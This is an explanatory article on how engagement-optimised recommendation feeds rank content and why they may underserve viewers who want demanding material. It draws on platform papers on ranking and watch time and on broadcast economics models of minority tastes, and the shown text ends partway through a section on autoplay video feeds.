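# How engagement-optimised recommendation feeds can favour a majority audience over viewers who want demanding content

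## What recommendation feeds optimise and what counts as demanding content

A recommendation feed is a list or stream of items that a prediction system chooses and orders for each user. Examples include the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page, the main Instagram feed and YouTube's feed of short vertical videos, Shorts. Social media services used to show posts mostly newest first. Instagram and Twitter (now X) moved to ranked feeds in 2016, and most large platforms now order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

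Engagement is a measurable action on an item: a click, a like, a comment, a share, or time spent watching. (YouTube uses the word only for viewing time, and classes clicks as "appeal" and likes and survey answers as "satisfaction".) People often complain that sensational or low-effort material attracts engagement most easily, so feeds poorly serve people who want lectures, long analyses or difficult films. This complaint combines several claims, and judging them requires knowing how a feed works and being clear about what "demanding" means.

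### One request to a feed

X's For You feed is the easiest to examine because X has published much of its code. According to the documentation from X (2026), each request begins with the user's recent likes, replies and other actions, and the list of accounts the user follows. One store supplies recent posts from those accounts. To find posts from the rest of X, a model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, compares it with a similar list for every post, and keeps the closest matches. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked authors.

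A second model takes each surviving post and predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, watch its video or follow its author. It also predicts unwelcome reactions such as muting, blocking and reporting. The ranking formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Finally, it sorts the list and checks the top again for spam, violence and deleted posts.

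In August 2026 X published the weights too, according to the TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with an AI's help, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 0.004 for each second of viewing and −234 for a report to the moderators. Suppose, as an invented example, that a joke has an 8% chance of a like from some user, a 1% chance of a reply and an expected viewing time of five seconds. It scores 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.11. A long post on monetary policy has half the joke's chance of a like or a reply but an expected viewing time of 20 seconds, so it scores 0.02 + 0.025 + 0.08 = 0.125 and ranks higher. If there is also a one in ten thousand chance that the user reports the long post, its score drops to about 0.102, below the joke's. The real formula has about sixty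 terms. According to the same blog post, a request starts with a few thousand candidates, of which 50 remain after ranking and 35 are shown.

Other services follow much the same sequence. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models that predict reactions well need a lot of computing power, so methods that need less first cut the catalogue down to a small set. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Instagram's owner, Meta, reports that Instagram's last and most careful round of ranking scores a few hundred candidates per request. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) notes that short-video services make predicted watch time, or the predicted share of a clip that the viewer will finish, a main part of the formula. The division into stages may not last. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes a single system that both finds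 and ranks candidates, though the Chinese search company Baidu, which built it, has so far used it only to find them.

LinkedIn logs each time a member sees a post and uses it as a training example, from which the model learns to predict what the member did, if anything. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company randomly discards nine in ten of the examples without a click and updates the model every day. The feed therefore produces the data for later training, but that data has no record of how a member would have reacted to a post the feed never showed them.

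### What it means for a platform to maximise something

People often say that a platform maximises engagement, watch time or profit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a claim can refer to any of four levels of objective.

The highest level is the company's goals, such as revenue or retention. Retention means whether users keep coming back, and companies usually measure it by daily or monthly active users. Below these are individual teams' goals for six to twelve months. To see whether a team has met its goal, the company compares ordinary users with a holdout group kept on an older version of the system. Launch tests are shorter, giving a proposed change to some users and not others for a week or two. The company then decides whether to release the change to everyone based on the difference in clicks, impressions (each a showing of one item to one user) or other measures. The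 lowest level is the set of weights in the ranking formula, and only these directly affect how the system handles a given request.

In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) argues that platforms value engagement as a means to retention and would give up a good deal of it for more daily users. Teams still receive short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure than retention. Experiments support the link between engagement and retention. Users with engagement-ranked feeds typically show 1% to 9% more daily use in the long run than users with chronological feeds. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. These experiments compare the whole production system, including its spam filters and many other adjustments, with a simpler feed, so they do not isolate the effect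 of the engagement predictions.

No one knows exactly which weights would maximise retention. Finding out by experiment would take many large, long-running tests, and observational data mix the effect of the ranking with differences between the users. In practice engineers adjust the weights and watch the metrics they have. Chen and colleagues describe this process at Instagram in unusual detail. Automated tuning sets the weights against a few headline metrics, and each new term in the formula must pass a live test. They trust the number of sessions most, because each session is a separate decision to return.

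Instagram does not always choose changes that increase time spent, although predicted time spent is one of the terms in its ranking formula. It added a term that predicts whether a viewer will tap "See more" to request similar posts because the term raised a measure of interest in posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.63%, even though time spent in the feed fell by 0.118%. Instagram approved another term because it raised sessions by 0.066% in a two-week launch test. Eight weeks later, after engineers had retuned the weights around it, Chen and colleagues could no longer detect the gain. A launch test measures a change's effect only in the system as it is during the test, so the effect may not last once other parts of the system change.

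### Demanding, niche, long and good

Demanding content is material that requires sustained attention, prior knowledge or effort, such as a lecture, a long analysis or a difficult film. How demanding an item is depends partly on the viewer, since an introduction to calculus takes a mathematician no effort, so the term has to refer to what the item would require of most people who might come across it. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grades a related property, content depth, on a seven-level scale by how far a video develops its topic.

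People discussing feeds tend to confuse demanding content with niche, long or high-quality content. Niche content is material that few users value highly and most would skip. High-quality content is well made, accurate or otherwise good of its kind. The four properties often occur together, and a university lecture may have them all, but content can also have some without the others.

| Example | Demanding | Niche | Long | High quality |
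|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour stream of a log fire | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Documentary on a financial crash, with millions of viewers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-minute proof that the primes never run out | Yes | Fairly | No | Yes |
| Clip of a rare locomotive passing a station | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Mumbled, error-filled seminar on Byzantine coinage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

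Evidence about one column does not necessarily apply to another. If a platform gives more room to clips of up to three minutes, the log fire and the documentary are both shown less, and the proof about primes may be shown more. If a feed favours items that are already popular, the locomotive is shown less and the documentary is shown more.

Platforms use the word "quality" in a technical sense. A quality signal is a score for an item that does not depend on who is viewing it, such as a rating for clickbait or informativeness. YouTube, for example, employs external evaluators to judge how an "average viewer" might perceive a video. These evaluators can catch a misleading title, but their judgement is a poor guide to whether the few hundred people who collect the coins would love the coinage seminar despite the mumbling.

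### Two kinds of viewer who may lose

A retired engineer, for example, might love hour-long talks on bridge failures and finish almost every one the feed shows her, though most users would skip them. She clicks on what she would choose on reflection, so if the feed serves her badly, it has mispredicted her reactions, never tried showing her the right talks, or has too few talks to show.

A different problem arises when a nurse means to work through a series on the history of philosophy but swipes through clips for an hour after a night shift. The feed may predict his behaviour perfectly. If it still serves him badly, that is because what he clicks on when tired is not what he would choose on a free morning.

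In the engineer's case, behaviour is good evidence. A researcher can show bridge talks to people like her, see whether they watch, and compare the result with what the feed had been offering. Researchers can also check whether a system predicts less accurately for users with unusual tastes than for everyone else. More behavioural data would not show whether the nurse enjoyed or regretted an hour of swiping, because the swiping would look the same either way. To find out, a researcher needs a measure that does not rely on clicks, such as an item-level survey (a question about one particular item, for example whether it was worth the user's time), a rating given the next day, or a choice made in advance.

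Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of this second type. Researchers asked 715 X users about their personal values, then scored how well the posts in each user's Following and For You feeds matched the answers. The Following feed draws on accounts the user has chosen. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in For You than posts that matched them. The researchers think this happens because people reply to what angers them and the ranking counts those replies as interest. Asking users about their values allowed the researchers to detect a mismatch that click records would not reveal. However, the study concerned values rather than difficulty, and people may describe themselves in a questionnaire as they would like to be.

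Many people are in both positions at once, but the distinction matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other, or make it worse. For example, more accurate click prediction would bring the engineer more bridge talks, but it could bring the nurse more clips.

### Why harm to a minority needs explaining

A television channel can show only one programme at eight in the evening, so its choice displaces every other programme for all its viewers. A recommendation feed chooses separately for each person. YouTube promises a "highly personalized and unique viewing experience for everyone" and tells creators that its algorithm follows the audience. If a feed responded only to each viewer's own tastes, an engineer who wanted talks about collapsed bridges would get them, whatever a billion other users preferred. She should also be better off than she was with broadcast television, when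 no channel would have given the subject an hour a night. Anyone who claims that majority taste crowds out her talks has to show how other people's behaviour changes what she sees.

Feeds could come to favour the majority through the way they predict engagement. Cunningham writes that the best predictors of whether a person will engage with an item are often that person's record with similar items and other users' reactions to this one. YouTube likewise compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. LinkedIn's engineers found that a model given up to a thousand of a member's past impressions could do without about 80% of the older system's input features, but still needed measures of each post's popularity. Using other people's reactions is not a problem in itself, since a talk that other bridge enthusiasts finish is probably good. It could become a problem if most of the reactions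 behind a prediction came from people unlike the viewer. Hertel and colleagues note that very active members dominate LinkedIn's daily training data, though they have so far seen no sign that this makes the model worse for members who visit less.

Launch tests can also favour the majority, because their headline results are averages. If a change led 95% of users to open an app 1% more often and the other 5% to open it 10% less often, total sessions would rise by 0.45%, assuming everyone started from the same level. That is nearly seven times the gain that led Instagram to approve the term whose effect later faded.

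## Which viewers a media company has reason to serve

The average result of a launch test can hide a loss to a few users. A company that noticed the loss might still accept it, because serving those users may bring in too little money. Economists began studying this problem in the days of radio, when a station could broadcast only one programme at a time to everyone within range. Their models concern minority tastes, so they apply to demanding content only when few people want it or when it is expensive to make. They give little reason to expect companies to neglect a difficult documentary that millions want to see.

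### Three stations and one majority

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner published a model of programme choice in radio. He assumed that each listener wants one type of programme and switches off if no station offers it. Every listener is worth the same to a station, so each station tries to get the largest audience it can. Stations that offer the same type of programme split its audience equally.

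Suppose 800 listeners want comedy, 200 want lectures, and three competing stations all broadcast comedy. Each station gets about 267 listeners. A station that switched to lectures would get only 200, so none switches, and the lecture audience gets nothing. A company that owned all three stations would offer both comedy and lectures, because a second comedy station would only take listeners from its first, while a lecture station would bring in 200 new ones.

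*The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005) illustrates the Principle of Duplication with an example in which 67% of viewers will watch only game shows and the rest only sport. Two competing channels both show game shows, because half of the game-show audience is slightly larger than the whole sport audience.

Adding stations eventually helps the minority. If four stations all offer comedy, each gets 200 listeners, the same number a lecture station would get. If five do, each gets only 160, so one of them would gain by switching to lectures. It takes many more stations to serve rarer tastes. If only ten listeners in 1,000 want lectures and the rest want comedy, no station gains by offering lectures until there are a hundred stations.

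This arithmetic assumes that a station costs nothing to run. If each needs 250 listeners to cover its costs, the original audience supports three comedy stations and no lecture station, however many frequencies are free. A single owner would drop the lectures too. *Is Having More Channels Really Better?* models broadcasters that choose a programme's quality as well as its type, and finds that an industry with more competitors may also offer lower quality.

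Steiner's favourable view of the single owner depends on listeners accepting only their first choice. *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (Beebe, 1977) gives counterexamples. If the 200 lecture enthusiasts will accept comedy when nothing else is on, the single owner can keep all 1,000 listeners with one comedy station and has no reason to pay for lectures. Competing stations would offer lectures, but only once there were six of them, because five stations could each get 200 listeners from comedy.

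A company that runs a feed is in some ways like the single owner, because it gains little when one video takes viewers from another on the same service. Under Steiner's assumptions, it would have reason to serve the retired engineer who loves talks on bridge failures. Under Beebe's, that depends on what she does when the feed has no such talks. The company loses a viewer if she closes the app, but it may lose nothing if she watches a home repair video instead.

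### Why advertising ignores how much people care

In Steiner's model, a listener who mildly likes a programme counts the same as one who plans the week around it. Spence and Owen (1977), in *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare*, accounted for strength of preference by measuring a programme's value as the total amount its viewers would be willing to pay for it. They then compared advertising-funded television with pay television, which charges for each programme.

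According to a draft of their paper, included in Owen's *Economics and Freedom of Expression* (1974), an hour of prime-time programming cost American networks about $250,000. Advertisers paid about two cents per household for the six minutes of commercials in that hour, so a programme needed 12.5 million households to break even. Spence and Owen wrote that advertisers "only count heads", so it made no difference whether those households would have paid ten cents or ten dollars for the programme.

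This invented example shows how this affects a smaller but keener audience. In each case, willingness to pay falls evenly from the keenest viewer's level to zero.

| | Quiz show | Lecture series |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers if it is free | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Most that any viewer would pay | $1 | $2 |
| Total value to viewers if it is free | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Revenue at the most profitable single price | $250,000 | $250,000 |
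| Advertising revenue at two cents a viewer | $20,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose a quiz show and a lecture series are worth the same to their viewers, but the lecture series has half as many viewers. If each costs $15,000 to make, pay television will fund both, but advertising will fund only the quiz show.

Pay television has biases of its own. A single price captures only part of what the keenest viewers would pay, and it captures the smallest share when a few people value a programme highly and everyone else barely values it. Pay television is also biased against expensive programmes. If revenue is half of a programme's value, one that costs $1 million must be worth $2 million to viewers before a company will make it. The company would turn down a programme worth $1.9 million, at a loss to society of $900,000. Spence and Owen saw no obvious link between a programme's cost and its audience size,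 so this second bias could affect a long investigation even if it had wide appeal. They found that advertising makes both biases worse.

They also roughly estimated how much value viewers were missing. The United States had three national networks, and a fourth would have been worth about $4.7 billion a year to viewers and cost $800 million. Funded by advertising, it would have made almost no profit. The figures rely on other economists' estimates of what households would pay for more channels, but the benefit to viewers is so much larger than the cost that it would still exceed the cost even if the estimates were far off.

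Anderson and Gabszewicz point out that advertisers value some viewers more than others. Advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy what they sell, so a small audience of structural engineers may be worth more than a larger one of schoolchildren. Ambrus, Calvano and Reisinger add that viewers whom an advertiser can reach through only one outlet are worth more than viewers whom several outlets share. A specialist audience that goes nowhere else could therefore earn an outlet more than its size suggests. But these premiums depend on what viewers buy and where else advertisers can reach them, so a programme can still matter a great deal to viewers who are worth little to advertisers.

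### Depending on people with similar tastes

Someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota, will find a restaurant only if enough other people there want it too. Waldfogel (1999) uses this example in *Preference Externalities* to introduce the effect named in the title, in which each consumer's options depend on how many others share the same tastes. The effect requires tastes to differ and products to have high fixed costs, which do not depend on the number of customers. Anderson and Waldfogel, in *Preference Externalities in Media Markets*, describe both conditions as fundamental features of media industries.

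Other people can also make a consumer worse off. In another of Waldfogel's examples, a fruit seller needs ten customers to survive. A town has five people who eat only apples and five who prefer bananas but will buy apples if there are no bananas. Together they support one apple seller. Then five people who eat only bananas move in. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with only five and puts it out of business. The apple eaters lose their fruit even though there are as many of them as before.

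Waldfogel looked for these effects in 246 American radio markets in 1997. Markets with a million more residents had about two more stations and one more programming format. Listeners benefited mainly from having more people like themselves in their market. Formats aimed at black listeners attracted 61% of black listening but only about 3% of white listening. In markets with a million more black residents, the share of black residents listening at any given time was about three percentage points higher, with no detectable difference among white residents. In markets with a million more white residents, the share of white residents listening was 0.4 points higher, with no detectable difference among black residents.

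Radio provides weaker evidence of harm. In the 1999 version of Waldfogel's study, a larger black population was associated with fewer stations aimed at white listeners, but white listening hardly fell, probably because so many such stations remained. The published version, Waldfogel (2003), reports much smaller effects between groups than within them, and the effects between groups vary in direction.

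Newspapers provide clearer evidence of harm. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* examines sales in more than 10,000 postal districts across 269 American metropolitan areas, most of which had only one or two daily papers. Black residents were more likely to buy a paper where the black population was larger, and less likely where the white population was larger. White residents were more likely to buy one where the white population was larger, and the size of the black population made no difference. The study also found that coverage, measured by how papers assigned reporters to subjects, depended on the racial make-up of the area. When nearly everyone must share one paper, moving a reporter to suit one group may reduce the coverage another group wants.

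Fewer options for a minority are not necessarily a mistake, because a station for 200 people may cost more than it is worth to them. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel stress in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* that a gap in variety does not by itself show bias. One has to compare the value of the missing station with its cost, as Spence and Owen did for the fourth network.

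The engineer depends on strangers much as these radio listeners do. A feed can choose videos for her alone, but someone has to make the bridge talks first, and few people will make them without an audience. The newspaper findings are most relevant to what a service's users must still share, such as the layout of its home screen.

### The marginal user

A company that already has a large audience must decide whose wishes to consider when it changes its service. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, examined this choice for a monopolist that sets both the price and the quality of a product. A marginal user is a person whose decision to join or leave depends on the change being considered. If the company improves its product, it can raise the price only by as much as the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, or that customer will leave. For a company with n customers,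 the rules are roughly these:

- the company gains if n × (value of the improvement to the marginal customer) is more than its cost;
- the company and its customers together gain if n × (average value of the improvement to customers) is more than its cost.

Suppose a magazine with 1,000 subscribers could add a long essay to each issue for $2,000. Subscribers value the essay at $4 on average, but those closest to cancelling value it at only $1. The magazine can raise its price by only $1, which brings in $1,000, so it leaves the essay out even though it would be worth $4,000 to readers. If the subscribers closest to cancelling instead valued the essay at $3 and the average subscriber at $1, the magazine would make the opposite error and add an essay that cost more than it was worth to readers. Spence's point is that prices reflect only how much the marginal customer values quality.

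On a free service the company has no price to raise, so it looks at who joins and who leaves. Imagine a change to a video service that makes each of its 100 existing users worse off by 3 units of value. They all stay, because the service is still better than anything else they could do with the time. The change also attracts 30 new users, who each gain 5 units. The number of active users rises from 100 to 130, and the change in total value is

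30 × 5 − 100 × 3 = −150.

A company that judged the change by active users would record 30% growth. Adding a format such as YouTube Shorts could have this effect, or it could please new users without making existing users worse off. Whether total value rises or falls depends on the size of the gains and losses. If existing users lost only 1 unit each, total value would rise by 50.

Existing users would have more influence if they were more willing to leave. If 40 of them left, the service would have 90 active users, and the company would have a reason to reverse the change. Because influence depends on willingness to leave, the people who get the most from the service have the least protection. An enthusiast who gets 50 units of value can lose 20 and still stay, while a casual user who gets 1 unit will leave over a loss of 2, so only the casual user's loss lowers the count of active users.

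Real companies have more information than this. A company that tracks sessions, as Instagram does, could notice if the enthusiast visited less often. If it keeps a holdout group for long enough, it can also detect when people leave long after the change that annoyed them. The argument is therefore strongest for losses that do not alter behaviour, such as when a viewer watches for as long as before but enjoys it less.

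The marginal user may want more demanding material. Once most casual viewers in a country have joined a service, the people who have yet to join may be those who find it shallow. The company would then have a reason to add lectures, and its existing audience might be served less well.

Personalisation weakens the argument further. Sibly (2007) models a monopolist that has to supply every type of customer with the same quality, for cost or political reasons. A feed can instead show clips to the 30 newcomers and leave everyone else's recommendations alone. Existing users need not lose anything unless the change affects something they all share, or the feed shows clips to people who do not want them.

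### Subscriptions and competitors

Subscriptions can make a small audience worth serving. Suppose 50,000 people each pay $10 a month for a service devoted to lectures. They bring in $6 million a year. If the same people each watched 20 lectures a month on a free service that earned two cents per view, they would bring in $240,000 a year.

A flat monthly fee is a poorer guide to how much viewers value a programme than the pay-television prices that Spence and Owen had in mind. A subscriber who would pay $40 a month for one lecture series pays the same $10 as someone about to cancel. A large subscription service with a mixed audience therefore has the magazine's problem, and will focus most on subscribers who might leave. Charging also shuts out viewers who would have enjoyed a programme but not enough to pay for it, although serving one more viewer costs almost nothing. In the example of the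 quiz show and the lecture series, the most profitable price for the lectures is $1, which excludes half the people who would have watched them for free.

A neglected audience is an opening for a rival, but Anderson and Gabszewicz find that the outcome of competition depends on where broadcasters get their money. When advertisers pay well, broadcasters compete hard for the largest audience and may end up offering nearly the same thing. When advertising is weak and broadcasters depend on subscriptions, they have a reason to differ, because similar services would have to compete on price. They may even become more different than viewers would like. A new video service also has to attract both viewers and video makers, and neither group has much reason to join without the other.

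### What cheap distribution leaves scarce

Waldfogel ended his radio study with some optimism about new technology. CD Radio planned to broadcast 100 channels by satellite, including one for rock music in Spanish. A listener in Fargo who wanted that music would no longer need enough neighbours with the same taste, because listeners across the country could support the channel together. In 2004 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, popularised a broader version of this idea as the "long tail". He argued that once storage and distribution cost almost nothing, sellers could profit from a huge number of items that each appeal to few people, and that recommendations would help customers find them.

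Much of this reasoning holds for video. If one person in 100,000 loves talks on bridge failures, the Fargo area, which had about 150,000 people at the time of the newspaper study, would have one or two of them, while a service with two billion users would have 20,000. The service can store a talk for them without removing a comedy, so Steiner's model of stations no longer describes the problem well. Lower fixed costs also make what a person can get depend less on what other people like. In Waldfogel's fruit example, if a seller needed only one customer, the town would have both apples and bananas.

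Production is still expensive, however. At two cents a viewing, 20,000 viewers bring in $400 for each talk. That may be enough for an engineer with slides and a webcam, but it will not pay for a film crew to visit the bridges. A larger market does not necessarily produce more variety, because companies may spend the extra revenue on improving a few products. Chicago had over fifty times Fargo's population and could have supported 53 newspapers if they had cost the same to run in both cities, but *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* finds that it had the equivalent of about five equal-sized ones. A typical Chicago paper employed 150 reporters and editors, against 20 in Fargo. If viewers come to expect the standards of the best-funded videos, even a small audience will cost more to satisfy.

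Screen space is also limited. A phone shows one short video or a few thumbnails at a time. Even with personalisation, the engineer can lose space to a layout decision that applies to everyone, such as giving a row of the home screen to short clips. Within her own feed, a talk has to outrank everything else the system could show her, and a bigger catalogue puts more videos in competition for the same few places.

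Cheap distribution does not give viewers more time to watch. Anderson and Gabszewicz reported that the average American already watched more than four hours of television a day in the early 2000s. The nurse who swipes through clips after a night shift has already found a series on the history of philosophy, but it competes with the clips for the same hour, and a larger catalogue also gives him more clips to choose from.

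People sometimes join together to pay for something that the market will not fund. Spence and Owen noted that clubs and societies often publish newsletters and academic journals that commercial publishers do not. An engineering society could pay for the bridge talks this way, and a video service could distribute them at almost no extra cost. The society would still have to decide what to charge its members. Spence and Owen thought such decisions would be hardest where some members value the product far more than others.

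## How ranking by watch time and engagement selects content

A ranking formula built on predicted engagement may work against a retired engineer who wants talks on bridge failures, depending on which reactions the service predicts and how well it predicts hers.

### Why platforms gave up newest-first feeds

Services adopted ranked feeds because people use a service more when its feed is ranked. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed for three months. Guess and colleagues (2023), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter began keeping a small group of users on a chronological feed in 2016, and Bandy and Lazovich reported in 2022 that the group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These figures describe the services as they were several years ago.

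As in Facebook's 2018 test, the ranked feeds contained quality terms, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules against repetition. The tests measured only the people whose feeds changed. Their friends still had ranked feeds and posted as usual, so the tests don't show what would happen if a whole service went back to chronological feeds. Cunningham thinks the gap would be larger in that case, because people who visit less also give their friends less reason to visit.

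Even with an average fall of 20%, some people could still prefer a newest-first feed. Someone who follows six lecturers and wants to see every upload has little use for ranking, but without it, someone who follows 500 accounts sees whichever of them posted last.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's "Trending" page in 2008 was close to the majority-rule feed that critics describe. It was a single page that ranked videos by popularity, so a person who mostly watched cooking videos would find the latest sport and music there. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommendation system, recalled in a 2021 YouTube post that few people watched the videos on it and that most viewing came from searches and links on other sites.

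By early 2011 YouTube was using machine learning to maximise clicks. Goodrow told Business Insider that views soared, but that people often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try another video, and the system counted each click as a success even when the video was a disappointment.

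In March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that time watched would become the leading signal for its suggestions, although clicks would still count. Daily views fell by about 20% almost at once. According to the full interview with Goodrow, which VideoNuze reposted, the number of visitors held steady and total watch time rose. Some video makers lost much of their income. One had left a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and told Goodrow that the change had made the mortgage unaffordable.

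YouTube told creators that it did not matter whether a video lasted a minute or an hour. It made a similar change to its search that October, again reporting "less clicking, more watching".

### Turning minutes into a score

A feed has to rank videos before the viewer clicks on any of them. If the goal is to maximise watch time, the natural score is the expected watch time per impression, which is the chance of a click multiplied by the average time watched after one. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described how YouTube estimated this score with a single model.

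Their method adapts logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression adds up evidence from the features of each case to get a number s, then estimates the odds of a yes as e^s. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If a feed shows a video N times to similar viewers and k of them click, ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click as k / (N − k).

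YouTube's engineers changed how much each example counts in training. An impression without a click counts once. An impression with a click counts in proportion to the time the viewer then watched, so a 15-minute viewing counts 15 times if the unit is minutes. With T for the time watched after each click, the model now settles on

odds = ΣT / (N − k).

Dividing the top and bottom by N gives

odds = (ΣT / N) / (1 − k / N) = expected watch time per impression / (1 − click rate).

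*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) sets out this derivation and puts YouTube's click rate at around 1%. The denominator is then about 0.99, so the odds almost equal the expected watch time. To rank new candidates, the system computes e^s for each and sorts them by that value.

The following figures are invented, with click rates well above 1% to keep the numbers readable.

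| Video and viewer | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip with a misleading title, any viewer | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Celebrity clip, any viewer | 12% | 4 | 0.48 |
| Lecture, typical viewer | 2% | 15 | 0.30 |
| Lecture, interested viewer | 10% | 20 | 2.00 |

The celebrity clip ranks above the lecture for a typical viewer. For the engineer, the lecture ranks well above the clip, even though she is as likely as others to click on the clip. The formula does not penalise lectures, and their long viewing time is a large advantage. The lecture drops below the clip in her feed only if the model wrongly classes her as a typical viewer and gives the lecture 0.30.

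The model needs little information about her to avoid that mistake. If its estimate were a weighted average of the figures for interested and typical viewers, the lecture would outrank the clip once the figure for interested viewers had a weight of about 11%. In practice, the lecture competes with several hundred candidates, some of which will suit her better than a random celebrity clip, so a poor estimate could still rank it too low to appear on her screen.

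The approximation also slightly favours videos that attract many clicks. The model's odds for the celebrity clip would be 0.48 / 0.88, or about 0.55, which overstates its expected watch time by 14%. For the lecture, shown to a typical viewer, the odds overstate it by only 2%. At click rates near 1%, the error hardly matters.

### Did watch time solve the clickbait problem?

People who defend ranking by watch time point out that YouTube adopted it to reduce clickbait, and the example supports them. Ranking by clicks alone puts the misleading clip first and the lecture last, even for the engineer, while ranking by watch time reverses their positions for her. The 2012 change was probably a large improvement for people who want long, demanding videos.

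Ranking by watch time removes only the bad recommendations that people abandon. A sensational video that keeps people watching to the end gets full credit for every minute, whatever they think of it afterwards. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that critics inside and outside YouTube said its focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. According to their unnamed sources, YouTube had introduced an internal measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it should work.

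In August 2012 YouTube said it was choosing suggestions to increase viewing over the whole visit, so it counted the views that followed a suggested video as well as the view of that video. This can change the order in the example. Suppose people who watch the celebrity clip usually go on to watch 16 minutes of other clips, while the engineer closes the app after her lecture to think about it. The clip now scores 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 and the lecture still scores 2.0. If she usually follows one lecture with another, the lecture scores much higher than the clip. This kind of rule favours videos that lead people to watch more of anything on the service, which a satisfying lecture may or may not do.

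### Several predictions in one score

YouTube soon added other objectives to watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that chose the videos suggested beside the one a person was watching. Because a person can click on a video and end up disliking it, the model predicted both engagement and satisfaction for each of a few hundred candidates. Engagement covered clicks and time spent, while satisfaction covered likes, ratings and dismissals.

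The system combined these predictions by what the engineers called weighted multiplication, with weights they set by hand. They did not publish the weights. One simple version is

score = (expected minutes)^a × (predicted satisfaction)^b,

where a and b are the weights. Take the typical viewer again, and suppose the model predicts a 90% chance that he would rate the lecture highly if he watched it and a 50% chance for the celebrity clip. If both weights are 1, the lecture scores 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the clip scores 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24, so the lecture moves ahead. If the engineers reduce b to 0.5, the lecture scores about 0.28 and the clip about 0.34, and the clip is back on top. Nothing about the viewer or the videos has changed.

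Predicting many reactions with one model is difficult because what helps predict a click may not help predict a rating. YouTube's earlier design used the same internal layers for every prediction. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of it with eight small networks, with a separately learned mixture of them for each reaction. They tested both designs on YouTube using equal amounts of computation, and compared each with a smaller version of the old one. The new design increased time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with increases of 0.1% and 1.89% for the old design. The better model improved both measures, but engineers who adjust only the weights may still have to accept a loss in one to improve the other.

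Zhao and colleagues also addressed a flaw in the training data. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a video can collect clicks because the previous system placed it there. The researchers trained a small side network to estimate the effect of position, then left position out when the system ranked new candidates. This raised their engagement measure by 0.24%. They also described problems they had not solved, including the difficulty of learning about items with few viewers.

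YouTube has since said more about its aims than about its formula. PPC Land's *Subscribers Skip 90% of Uploads in Their Feed* (2026) covers an interview YouTube published in September 2026 with Todd Beaupré, a senior director at the company. Beaupré said that the system is meant to provide long-term value to the viewer and that no single metric measures this well. The weight given to each metric varies between people and even for the same person. Time spent may count for more on a television, for example, and a like for more on a phone, where it is easier to give. He also said the system learns separately how different audiences respond to a video, so a poor response from one audience need not stop the video from reaching another.

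This is close to what the engineer would need. But Beaupré gave no figures to support his account, as PPC Land points out, and a YouTube employee conducted the interview. Outsiders cannot check how well the system separates a small audience from the large one around it.

Services also differ in which reactions they reward. X's published weights give a reply the same value as 1,250 seconds (nearly 21 minutes) of viewing. A post that starts an argument can therefore rank above one that people read quietly for several minutes. A formula based on watch time would be more likely to rank the quietly read post higher.

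### When the next video plays by itself

TikTok, YouTube Shorts and similar feeds fill the screen with one video that starts without a click. The system records a watch time for every video it shows, even when the viewer swipes away at once. Some services also count replays, so the recorded time can exceed the video's length, as *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) notes. YouTube's weighted regression does not apply directly to these feeds. *CREAD* (2024), a paper on predicting watch time, explains that the method relies on most impressions going unclicked, whereas these feeds play every video without a click.

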